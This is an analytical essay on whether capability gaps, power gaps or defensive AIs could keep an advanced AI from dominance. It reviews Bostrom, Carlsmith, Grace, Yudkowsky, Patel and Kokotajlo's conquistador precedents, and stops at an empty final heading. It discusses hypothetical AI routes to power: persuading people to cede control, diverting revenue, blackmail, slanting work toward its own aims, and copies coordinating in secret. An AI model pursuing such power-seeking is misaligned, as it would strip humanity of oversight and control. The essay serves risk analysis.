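# Could Gaps in Capability or Power, or Defensive AI, Keep an Advanced AI from Dominance?

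## What would it mean for a gap to keep an AI from dominance?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize power and deprive humanity of control over its own future. The best-known treatment of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Part of the dispute about it concerns motive. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, for example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Whether a hostile AI could win is a separate question that remains open however the dispute about motive is resolved.

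A gap contains an AI when the AI is free to act in the world but lacks the capability or power to become dominant. This differs from sealing a system off, which prevents it from acting on the world at all. A new AI may own nothing and command nobody, while its opponents hold the armies, the factories and the courts, and may have capable AIs of their own.

### Capability, power and dominance

Capability is how well a system performs tasks such as planning, persuading, programming and research. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, and it depends on resources, position, allies and trust as well as on capability. Great power doesn't require unusual capability. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) gives the example of a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal, who could start a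 world war using ordinary human intelligence. A brilliant strategist without troops, by contrast, has great capability but little power.

Capability and power are easy to confuse because writers on AI risk focus on capabilities that help an AI gain power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts an AI as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. An AI could meet this standard of performance without yet holding any power, and Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially on a large scale.

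Dominance is control that the rest of the world combined could not reverse. An AI could reach it by first gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority in technology and other respects great enough to take over the world. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, distinguishes having this advantage from using it. A project might gain the advantage and then decide whether to use it to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

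The standard is very high. In the discussion below Grace's summary, one reader suggested that the United States may have met it just after the Second World War, when no other country had atomic bombs. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. Grace thought the United States could plausibly have dominated that way, but noted that it was already a large fraction of the world and that a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have done the same.

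Whether the advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler has to withstand every later attack. An AI that could never dominate might therefore still do enormous harm. Sotala coined the term "major strategic advantage" for this lower level of advantage, which is enough for an AI to cause a global catastrophe that kills ten million people or more.

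Losing control can also take several forms. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes between AIs holding illegitimate power over people, destroying people's capacity to build good lives, and leaving humanity with no influence over the course of civilization. He concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely strong AIs, and that the case for expecting AIs that strong is speculative.

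### The takeover argument

Versions of the argument differ in length. Sotala finds two steps in Bostrom and others: an AI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would let it take over the world. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, organize the case around four questions: why AIs might seek power, how they might get it, why this could end in catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. Carlsmith uses six premises. With the parts about motive and deployment set aside, three premises remain:

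1. **Superiority:** an AI becomes more capable than the people who oppose it, even when they use their best tools.
2. **Conversion:** the AI turns its capability into enough power to take control.
3. **Failed resistance:** nobody, human or AI, stops it in time.

If all three premises hold, the AI gains dominance. To defeat the argument, an opponent has to show that at least one premise is false and will stay false for as long as hostile AIs might try to gain dominance.

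Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in 2022. Both figures account for every step leading to the catastrophe, including whether anyone builds such systems and whether they seek power at all, so neither is an estimate of a hostile AI's chance of winning.

An AI might fail to become dominant because its capability gap over people is too small, because the power gap in humanity's favor is too large, or because its lead over other AIs is too small. Debaters often switch from one of these reasons to another. "We have the army" is an argument about power and "the other laboratories are only months behind" is about the AI's lead, so refuting one doesn't refute the other.

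### Too little ahead of people with good tools

A small capability gap counts against the superiority premise. The relevant comparison is with organized groups and their equipment rather than a lone expert. Carlsmith notes that an AI could far outperform the best individual workers and still not beat the best human collectives equipped with the best technology, including AI that works as its makers intended. Being better than human is also far short of being able to do anything that physics permits. To get from one to the other by improving itself, an AI might need more computing power, more data and many rounds of real-world trial and error.

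Sotala observes, however, that an AI would need only the abilities that matter for a takeover, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. It need not surpass people at everything. How skilled it would have to be at each depends on the world's defenses. For example, a level of skill in biological attack that is dangerous to an unprepared world may be harmless to one with good countermeasures.

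By late 2026, it is no longer accurate to describe AI as weaker than people at most intellectual work. In 2024, Bales already listed game-playing and predicting protein structures among the fields where AI far exceeded human ability. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call AI coding agents crucial to AI engineering, and say this is arguably an early stage of a loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Expectations have risen with this progress. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect AI to match the most competent humans within a decade, and that a few researchers think it already does.

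Counting on AI to be bad at thinking is already a weak defense. Well-equipped organizations provide a stronger one if they stay ahead of any single AI, but to do that they have to keep pace with AI's progress.

### Far ahead in skill, far behind in resources

A large power gap counts against the conversion premise. Even if the AI is as clever as its most worried critics suppose, it needs money, machines, time and cooperation to carry out its plans. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the related point that even AIs that surpass people generally might not speed up technological progress much, because running experiments, building supply chains for specialized materials and complying with regulation all take time.

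*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes two sources of human leverage over an AI. The AI may depend on things that people supply, such as labor and chips, and people may be able to penalize it if cooperation breaks down. In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. If people get enough to keep human labor, institutions and infrastructure going, the AI works at full productivity. Otherwise it works at a fraction θ of full productivity, so a higher θ means the AI depends less on people.

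Suppose that AI has made resources in human hands five times as productive. People then need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were without AI. Suppose also that a fifth is enough to sustain the labor and infrastructure on which the AI relies. An AI that cares nothing for people still gains by letting them have slightly more than that fifth if working without them would reduce its output by a larger share, that is, if θ is below 0.8. The AI's capability, which the model treats as output per unit of resources, cancels out of this condition. An AI a thousand times as productive would therefore face the same choice if it depended on people just as much.

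If the AI needs nothing from people (θ = 1), only their ability to do damage could keep it from dominance. In the same example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to shrink. A more capable AI should depend less on people, and as its output grows, any fixed amount of damage is a smaller fraction of it. The model assumes both trends rather than deriving them. Robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing would end the dependence, while a steady flow of new tasks for people might prolong it. The model covers the terms of a peaceful bargain, so it does not show who would win a fight. It does give a clear reason to distinguish the power gap from the capability gap. In the model, the AI's dependence on people and its exposure to damage protect them, and greater capability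 weakens that protection only to the extent that it reduces one or the other.

The power gap can also close without a struggle. Bales and colleagues list three ways AIs might acquire power. They might be extraordinarily capable, they might be so numerous that together they have great influence, or people might give them power because they are useful, as a military might give AI control of its drones. Sotala describes a company whose AI officially only gives advice but effectively controls the company's resources, because the advice has never been wrong and no employee will risk their job by going against it.

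### Too little ahead of other AIs

A small lead counts against the premise that resistance fails. The lead is how far one AI is ahead of the next best AIs, in capability or in months, and it can be small by one measure but large by the other. Grace reports Bostrom's reasoning that, if progress accelerates, a project that starts only slightly behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. She also notes that extreme capability alone does not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Copies of one AI could together outproduce all of humanity and still serve many owners with conflicting aims, since most technologies have spread among many owners.

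Much recent writing applies Bostrom's term to countries competing to build AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that, past a certain point, the leading country could keep or widen its lead indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues cite two objections. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligent AI, and other analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Both objections concern rival states, and they apply to a hostile AI only if somebody notices it in time and has the means to respond.

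A defensive AI under human direction is both a tool for people and a rival to the attacker. It narrows the capability gap between people and the attacker, and the attacker also needs a lead over it. How much it helps depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is the resources needed for a successful attack compared with those needed to prevent one.

Close competition between AIs can also be dangerous. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each achieve a decisive strategic advantage with enough preparation. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to act first, so each has a reason to act early, even with a low chance of success. Their attempts might kill a great many people even if they fail. A balance among AIs also does not guarantee that people keep control. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have little power in the world even though no single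 person or institution rules it.

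## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

People control what happens to chimpanzees. They can cut down or protect the forests where chimpanzees live, and chimpanzees have no comparable power over people. A common explanation is that people are more intelligent, and many writers on AI risk infer that an AI more intelligent than people would control what happens to humanity. The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, calls this worry the "gorilla problem" and notes that gorillas and humans share almost 98 percent of their genes. Intelligence in these debates means capability across a wide range of tasks, so the comparison bears on the conversion premise, that an AI could turn its capability into power.

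### The chimpanzee argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the comparison forcefully in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, had argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He wrote that a smart person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in tools, books and institutions. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain would achieve little more in today's world than a clever person does.

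Yudkowsky responds by asking whether any argument of this kind would also have shown that humans could never become much more powerful than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the smartest of them have never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon.

He also describes how a gap in intelligence could become a gap in power. The more capable side can use strategies that the other side would not recognize as strategies even if it saw them in advance. A person in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger. But the air conditioner example also supports Chollet's argument, because people in 1517 were born with much the same brains as people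 in 2017 and lacked five centuries of other people's discoveries.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence determined power, the rare people with extraordinary IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human minds are too alike for this to be more than weak evidence about what an AI could do. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each of which half the population carries. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024), which is too few for natural selection to favor the combination strongly. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually, and even the mathematician John von Neumann had the same basic equipment as everyone else. An AI might have a brain a hundred times larger than his, or think a million times faster.

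The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero supports this reply. It began without any record of human games, played against itself for three days, and surpassed everything human players had learned about Go. The best human performance is clearly not an upper limit for machines. But Go is a closed game in which both sides start equal and can win through better play alone. The program's success is evidence that a large capability gap is possible, but we can infer little from it about how much power the gap would bring against an opponent who starts with nearly all the resources.

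### What separated people from chimpanzees

The comparison also assumes that people became powerful because of their intelligence. The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts this in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Human brains are roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees have better working memory and beat people at some video games, including games set in complex mazes. People stand out because they can learn language, learn readily from one another and cooperate closely within their groups. Over time these abilities gave them two things that chimpanzees lack: symbolic language, in which they can express and develop complex ideas, and cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on the inventions of the last.

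Vinding calls both of these "zero-to-one" differences and argues that no AI could repeat them. Humanity went from having no physics to predicting the motions of the planets, and an AI could only make the predictions more accurate. People harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, while chimpanzees harvest no energy beyond what they digest, and an AI could only raise the human figure. People should also be able to understand a superior AI far better than chimpanzees understand people. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish don't understand humans because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans already have sciences of mind that apply to minds more capable than their own.

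Vinding is right that language and science can't be invented for the first time again, but a difference of degree can still be decisive. Two countries may both have science and industry, and one may still defeat the other because it has better weapons. Knowing the general principles that an opponent must obey also isn't enough to predict its next move. Vinding himself warns against complacency about AI. He disputes the narrower claim that an improvement inside one machine would suddenly put it far ahead of everyone else.

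The timing of humanity's rise supports him on that point. A reader of the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes David Chapman's *Better without AI*. Chapman observes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution. Another reader dates the species to about 200,000 years ago and farming to about 12,000 years ago, so people lived without farming for some 94 percent of their history. Human power has grown much too fast since the Industrial Revolution for changes in the brain to explain it.

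Chapman may underrate early humans. One participant in the same discussion points out that early humans already depended on skills they had to learn from each other, such as cooking and grinding food. Even so, human power rose enormously while human brains stayed about the same. Chimpanzees accumulated almost nothing over the same period. Human dominance required a brain that could acquire a culture and add to it, but for most of history having such a brain was far from enough.

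Other species offer little support for a general rule that the smarter animal wins. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of chimpanzees and leopards, which live side by side. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees do not reshape the forest for their own purposes. Human dominance looks more like the result of crossing a single threshold. The essay leaves open whether a second threshold lies between people and AI, and its author has seen no reason to be as much as 90 percent confident that one does.

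Those who expect a second threshold can accept that culture was decisive and still argue that AIs will be better at it. A language model trains on more text than anybody could read in a lifetime, so it starts from what humanity has already written down. A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while copying an AI might take seconds or minutes, and every copy has what the original learned. A skeptic answers that a species either accumulates knowledge or does not, so AIs could differ from humans only in how fast they accumulate it.

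Speed alone could matter a great deal. Another participant imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed by the changes after a few waking days. People would be in that position if a civilization thought and acted thirty times as fast as they did. But the whole society would have to work at that speed, because a single fast mind in a slow world would spend much of its time waiting.

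### A genius in the Stone Age

The same reasoning applies to individuals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, as well as furniture, electronics and information. Bob is less intelligent but far more powerful, because he can use what other people discovered and accumulated over thousands of years. He also belongs to a much larger network, with global banking and instant messaging, whereas the height of coordination for Alice might be an occasional meeting of several tribes. Within Bob's own society, intelligence seems to matter much less, as Grace observes that today's geniuses live more or less like people of average intelligence.

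Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which Grace cites as the standard reference for this view, describes real cases. Readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* mention European explorers who died where hunter-gatherers knew how to live, and isolated peoples who forgot how to build boats after their numbers fell too low.

Grace concludes that an AI as intelligent as one person, working without a society, would achieve almost nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Access to society would help it as it helps a person, but being twice as intelligent as anyone else would only let it acquire a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as good. To develop better weapons than everyone else's, it would have to match the output of a large organization. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even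 with von Neumann's participation. An AI that did the work of a hundred of those people would have enlarged the workforce by only 0.1 percent.

Some problems are exceptions, as Grace acknowledges in a note. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but none can solve a ten, then society as a whole can't solve a ten either. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best person, yet ahead of all humanity. A single superior mind could therefore carry out a plan for gaining power if the only hard step were an insight of this kind, but not if the plan needed factories, shipments and thousands of separate experiments.

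Yudkowsky discounts the advantage of numbers for a different reason. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, since people can exchange thoughts only through slow speech and writing. But chess is close to the worst case for a crowd, because everyone has to agree on a single move. The staff of the Manhattan Project, by contrast, could divide their work into thousands of tasks and do them at the same time.

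Grace weakens her own objection by guessing that AIs would be better than people at extracting information from humanity's shared stock and at coordinating with each other. If so, tracing human power to society rather than to individual intelligence leaves AIs at least as well placed to gain it. She cautions that some human knowledge is not in any text, such as the know-how built into a factory, which even its owner may be unable to explain, and that AIs would also need positions in society that let them use what they know.

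A moderately superhuman AI would probably sell its work, as most people do, rather than build up a private stock of inventions. Its discoveries would then become available to everyone, including its potential opponents, and its earnings would go to its owners. It could still exert some influence through its work. In Grace's example, an AI that writes advertisements might word them to further its own aims slightly while doing what the client asked.

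### How large could the advantage be?

Grace calls human-level capability a moving target because people keep acquiring better tools, including AI. An AI that made art on its own initiative would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who had an image generator. An AI agent, which pursues goals by itself, would then be competing with people who direct similar AI as a tool.

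Grace sees some advantages for the agent. It may be impossible to build an equivalent tool, and an agent can consider the final goal at every step. It can also use its abilities without the delay of picking up a tool and putting it down. She thinks this delay matters mainly for small, quick tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can take the time to find a calculator before a large financial decision.

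A reader of her essay disagrees, arguing that if an AI is better than a person, then two AIs are better than a person with an AI, because the person slows the AI down. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* makes a similar point about research, saying it would make little sense for progress to wait for human brains that reason a hundred times more slowly. Which side is right depends on how often a person has to step in. One human decision a week barely slows a project, but if every result needs human approval, people become the slowest part of the process and their employers have a reason to remove them. Keeping people in charge of AI tools therefore protects against AI agents most reliably when a few large decisions determine the rest of the work.

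The advantage also depends on headroom, which is how much better than people it is possible to do. No machine can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe. Forks can hardly be improved, and the weather is so chaotic that an AI probably could not forecast it much further ahead than people do. If most important tasks were like these, even enormous intelligence would bring little power. But Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom, and she expects to find it in tasks where thinking speed is the main limit, where people use clumsy methods, or where success means doing better than an opponent.

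Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, add that the takeover argument requires only that AIs be better at taking over the world than people are at defending themselves, not that there be headroom in every task. Takeover is a competitive task, and Grace thinks competitive tasks are among those likely to have a lot of headroom. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* gives a physical example of how much better than human engineering a design can be: ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in every cell. The first key point in *The Problem*, a later statement from MIRI, is that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities.

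Having a lot of room for improvement does not guarantee rapid progress. Yudkowsky himself estimated that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but their computers ran no faster, AI progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because experiments would still take computing time. Grace also sketches a future in which there turns out to be little room for improvement. In that future, science has a brief golden age, but it advances very fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine.

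Lack of trust may further reduce what an AI gains from its skill. People do not understand AIs well enough to know how they will behave. An employer might therefore prefer a person, or a person with a simple tool, to an AI agent that is just as good at the job. The employer loses little by this while the two are about equal, but loses more as the AI becomes more capable, and Grace accepts that a large enough advantage would outweigh the distrust. Rendall and colleagues describe the role of coding agents in AI engineering as crucial, which suggests that employers will give AIs important work without having solved the problem of trust.

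### When the other side starts with more

Grace questions whether the more intelligent side tends to win at all. Money, social standing, allies and visible trustworthiness also help people gain power, and AIs may have little of any of these. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not control them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace also notes that many people famous for their minds, such as writers and comedians, succeed by displaying their intelligence, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, become rich and famous less often.

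These facts all come from within the human range, which Yudkowsky would say is too narrow for us to learn anything from. Grace and Vinding reply that the range is wide, at least in chess, where computers took about four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion. People do differ greatly in skill, but nobody has ever had a brain a hundred times the normal size or made thousands of working copies of themselves. The human evidence is therefore a fair guide to an AI somewhat more intelligent than the best people, but a poor guide to one far more intelligent.

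Grace traces the disagreement to an assumption about time. Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more of everything else. The takeover argument depends on Charlotte eventually having more control than David, and Grace knows of no reason to expect this. The outcome depends on how fast their resources grow. If David starts with a thousand times Charlotte's resources and hers grow 10 percent a year faster than his, she needs more than seventy years to catch up. If her resources double every year relative to his, she needs ten. Either way, David can use his larger resources to stop her before then if he sees what is happening.

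Humans may also set the rules that more intelligent AIs live under. In one future that Grace describes, AIs own no property, cannot vote, receive no pay and are widely distrusted, which mostly keeps them from gaining much power. The main remaining danger is that AIs might persuade people to hand them power by presenting themselves as an oppressed minority.

*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* describes what it would take to keep AIs in this position. Governments would have to ban free AIs or restrict them severely, and prevent them from holding wealth, for example in cryptocurrency. They would also have to find out whether an AI had blackmailed or recruited any powerful person. They would have to enforce these rules harshly throughout the world, because many people would profit from working with AIs. These requirements are demanding, but some of the AIs' disadvantages would exist at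 first without any enforcement. For example, an AI's owners collect the revenue from its work unless somebody changes the arrangement or the AI diverts the money.

Grace asks whether an AI somewhat more capable than the most capable person could overpower humanity. Jenner and Treutlein think this question is too narrow, because they expect developers to keep building more capable systems until one of them can. Some of what people want from AI, such as an end to all diseases, is very hard to achieve, and competition makes other tasks harder over time. If one political party uses an AI that places advertisements extremely well, the other needs an AI that can win an election against it. On this view, a power gap that prevents one year's AIs from overpowering humanity only postpones the problem.

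Jenner and Treutlein's reply assumes that people's defenses stay roughly where they are. In the discussion afterward, a reader pointed out that the capability needed for a takeover also rises as people learn to control AIs and use some to monitor others. The reader added that weapons have made individual soldiers far more powerful over the centuries, but no single soldier can take over the world, because everyone else has better weapons too. One of the two authors agreed that their response had not dealt with this well, but gave two reasons to worry anyway. AI might improve too quickly for society to adapt, or AIs might stay within the law while people, who still owned the economy on paper, found it harder and harder to get what they wanted. The argument therefore defeats the claim that present disadvantages will contain AIs forever, but leaves open whether defenses can improve as fast as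 AI capability.

### Authority, trust and automated firms

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues more broadly against equating intelligence with power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. His questioner asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized that, by the same definition, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people clearly do not have the most of it, and Patel suspects that extreme power may be more closely correlated with height.

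Patel thinks that strategy games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Outside such games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president great authority. Patel accepts that an AI could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that AIs are currently becoming more capable through training on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power.

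Several readers objected that intelligence may still be important for gaining power. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Leaders also need charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk, so the most intelligent person rarely wins, but intelligence may still help those who have these other traits. Another reader said an AI could win trust in ways no politician can, such as by talking to every voter individually. A third argued that power usually goes to people who can direct others, and that these people seldom understand what science would allow them to do. An AI might combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people.

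These replies are strong against the view that an AI cannot gain authority, but weaker against Patel's argument that people grant authority and can take it back as long as it depends on their cooperation.

Patel's contrast between individuals and nations may be the most useful part of the essay. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he notes that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals, but a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. He attributes this to spillovers, since people in smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organize projects as complex as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build a global empire. The correlation between nations doesn't prove that higher IQ makes them do better,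 since richer countries can also afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Trevithick's example doesn't depend on that correlation, and it shows that inventors may get very little of the power their inventions bring, even when their society gets a great deal.

Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world. One reader saw less difference between outcompeting and outthinking, because a company like Amazon outcompetes its rivals partly by thinking harder, as an organization, about its supply chain. But markets operate under laws that people can change. As long as governments can tax, regulate or close automated firms, the firms may be rich without being dominant. Governments would lose some of this control if the firms came to supply what they need to act, including their weapons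 and communications.

### One mind or a society of them

Grace's objections are strongest against the claim that one AI, somewhat more intelligent than any person, would soon overpower everyone else. Such an AI would be a very good employee or a very dangerous criminal, but it would add little to the world's total thinking, and it would need people's labor and equipment for most large projects.

A large population of AIs might be able to take over the world even if a single AI could not. Grace herself writes that a group of AIs with a combined capability slightly above von Neumann's probably could not do so, but that AIs as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. Ten thousand copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would supply as much labor as the hundred thousand people of the Manhattan Project, if the work divided equally well among them. The AI-risk writer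 Holden Karnofsky has put the possible number of copies in the hundreds of millions.

When Chollet complained that people who fear an intelligence explosion think only about individual minds, Yudkowsky replied that the word "individual" made no difference, because a hundred agents that pursue a goal coherently have the same effect on everyone else as a single agent would. His argument depends mostly on that coherence. Grace points out that corporations are also more capable than any individual, pursue goals and seek power, yet people mostly keep them under control. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a corporation contains only a small part of humanity, that its members only partly share its aims, and that it has no clear way to grow more powerful than everyone else. Copies of an AI could be far more numerous than a corporation's members, and more alike.

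Being alike should help copies cooperate, since they may share the same aims and can pass on what they learn directly, but it does not guarantee that they can conspire. The reader who raised the case of soldiers observed that many military coups fail because the plotters cannot rely on each other, and that coordination is harder when it has to be secret. Copies that work for different owners, on different tasks and under observation, would have to find one another and agree on a plan before their numbers could help them. Grace adds that most AI labor may go to the tasks that people assign. Only the labor that AIs spend on gaining power for themselves adds to the threat, and people can direct much of the rest against it.

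The chimpanzee argument gives little reason to think that one somewhat smarter mind would become dominant, since a single human among chimpanzees would not have done so either. It gives more reason to worry about a population of AIs that accumulated knowledge faster than people do, kept some of it to themselves and acted together. Even then, people would be in a stronger position than chimpanzees, because they have their own science, industry and organizations. A closer comparison is a meeting between two human societies, one with better technology and organization and the other with far more people.

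## What do small forces that conquered large societies show?

In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas, and a small Portuguese force seized major ports around the Indian Ocean. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that these conquests make it more plausible that an AI with few resources could take over the world. He is arguing against a simple model of conquest, which he describes in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In that model, an AI starts in a laboratory with hardly any money, so it would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

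### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Yucatan in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. He then left to fight a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. He defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital with heavy losses. Cortés returned for the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. They defeated between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztec warriors, completing the conquest little more than two years after Cortés first landed.

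Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro assured Atahualpa that he came in peace, then captured him in an ambush at their meeting. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him. Some Inca generals then helped Pizarro take the capital, Cuzco. Pizarro's puppet ruler, Manco Inca, later escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the city. The Spaniards did not control the whole region until 1572.

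Afonso de Albuquerque had a more limited aim, which was to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He helped the king of Portugal plan this in 1506 and had carried out the plan by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents were far richer and more numerous, and in several battles they had more cannons.

Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny fraction of the region's resources, only somewhat better technology and strategy, little knowledge of the place and internal divisions. Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves during the conquest, and Afonso's rivals at home eventually had him demoted. An AI might therefore not need wholly new weapons. Better software for drones, missile defense, cyberattacks, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough.

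Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the conquests. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned through experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. No AI will have practiced taking over the world, so Kokotajlo has to assume that greater intelligence could substitute for experience. An AI could read about every earlier conquest, but it would still lack the experience of carrying one out.

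### Who did the fighting

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall denies that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Kokotajlo's own figures support Restall. Spaniards made up about one in a hundred of the attackers in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, and the attacking and defending armies may have been about the same size. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, Restall presents the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

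SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* lists five factors that Restall uses to explain the outcome. One is that native people identified with their own community or city-state, not with an empire. The Tlaxcalans resented Aztec power and had no reason to defend it. Disease also weakened both the Aztec and Inca empires from within. Steel swords gave the Spaniards an advantage because they were longer and less brittle than obsidian blades, but cannons were hard to move and damp air often made gunpowder useless. Another factor is that Aztec warriors tried to take captives while Spaniards fought to kill, and the defenders had homes and families to protect. Finally, Restall places the conquest in a worldwide age of expansion in which the Aztecs and Incas had also been building empires.

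Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* criticizes Restall's book for sometimes attacking the cruder myths about European superiority, which few modern readers believe. That criticism doesn't affect his point about the allies.

Kokotajlo may also understate the invaders' military advantage. One reader of his essay responded by quoting a military historian who puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind the Old World's farming societies. On this account, horses, steel or disciplined formations would each have been enough, and a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. If so, the conquests are evidence about what a large gap in military technology makes possible, and winning with a large gap is much less surprising than winning with a small one.

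Replying to a similar argument about armor, Kokotajlo says that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He adds that the Aztecs nearly wiped out the Spaniards several times. Both views may be partly right. The Spaniards could win battles against much larger forces, but they could not have captured or held an empire without local people to fight for them.

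### The argument about disease

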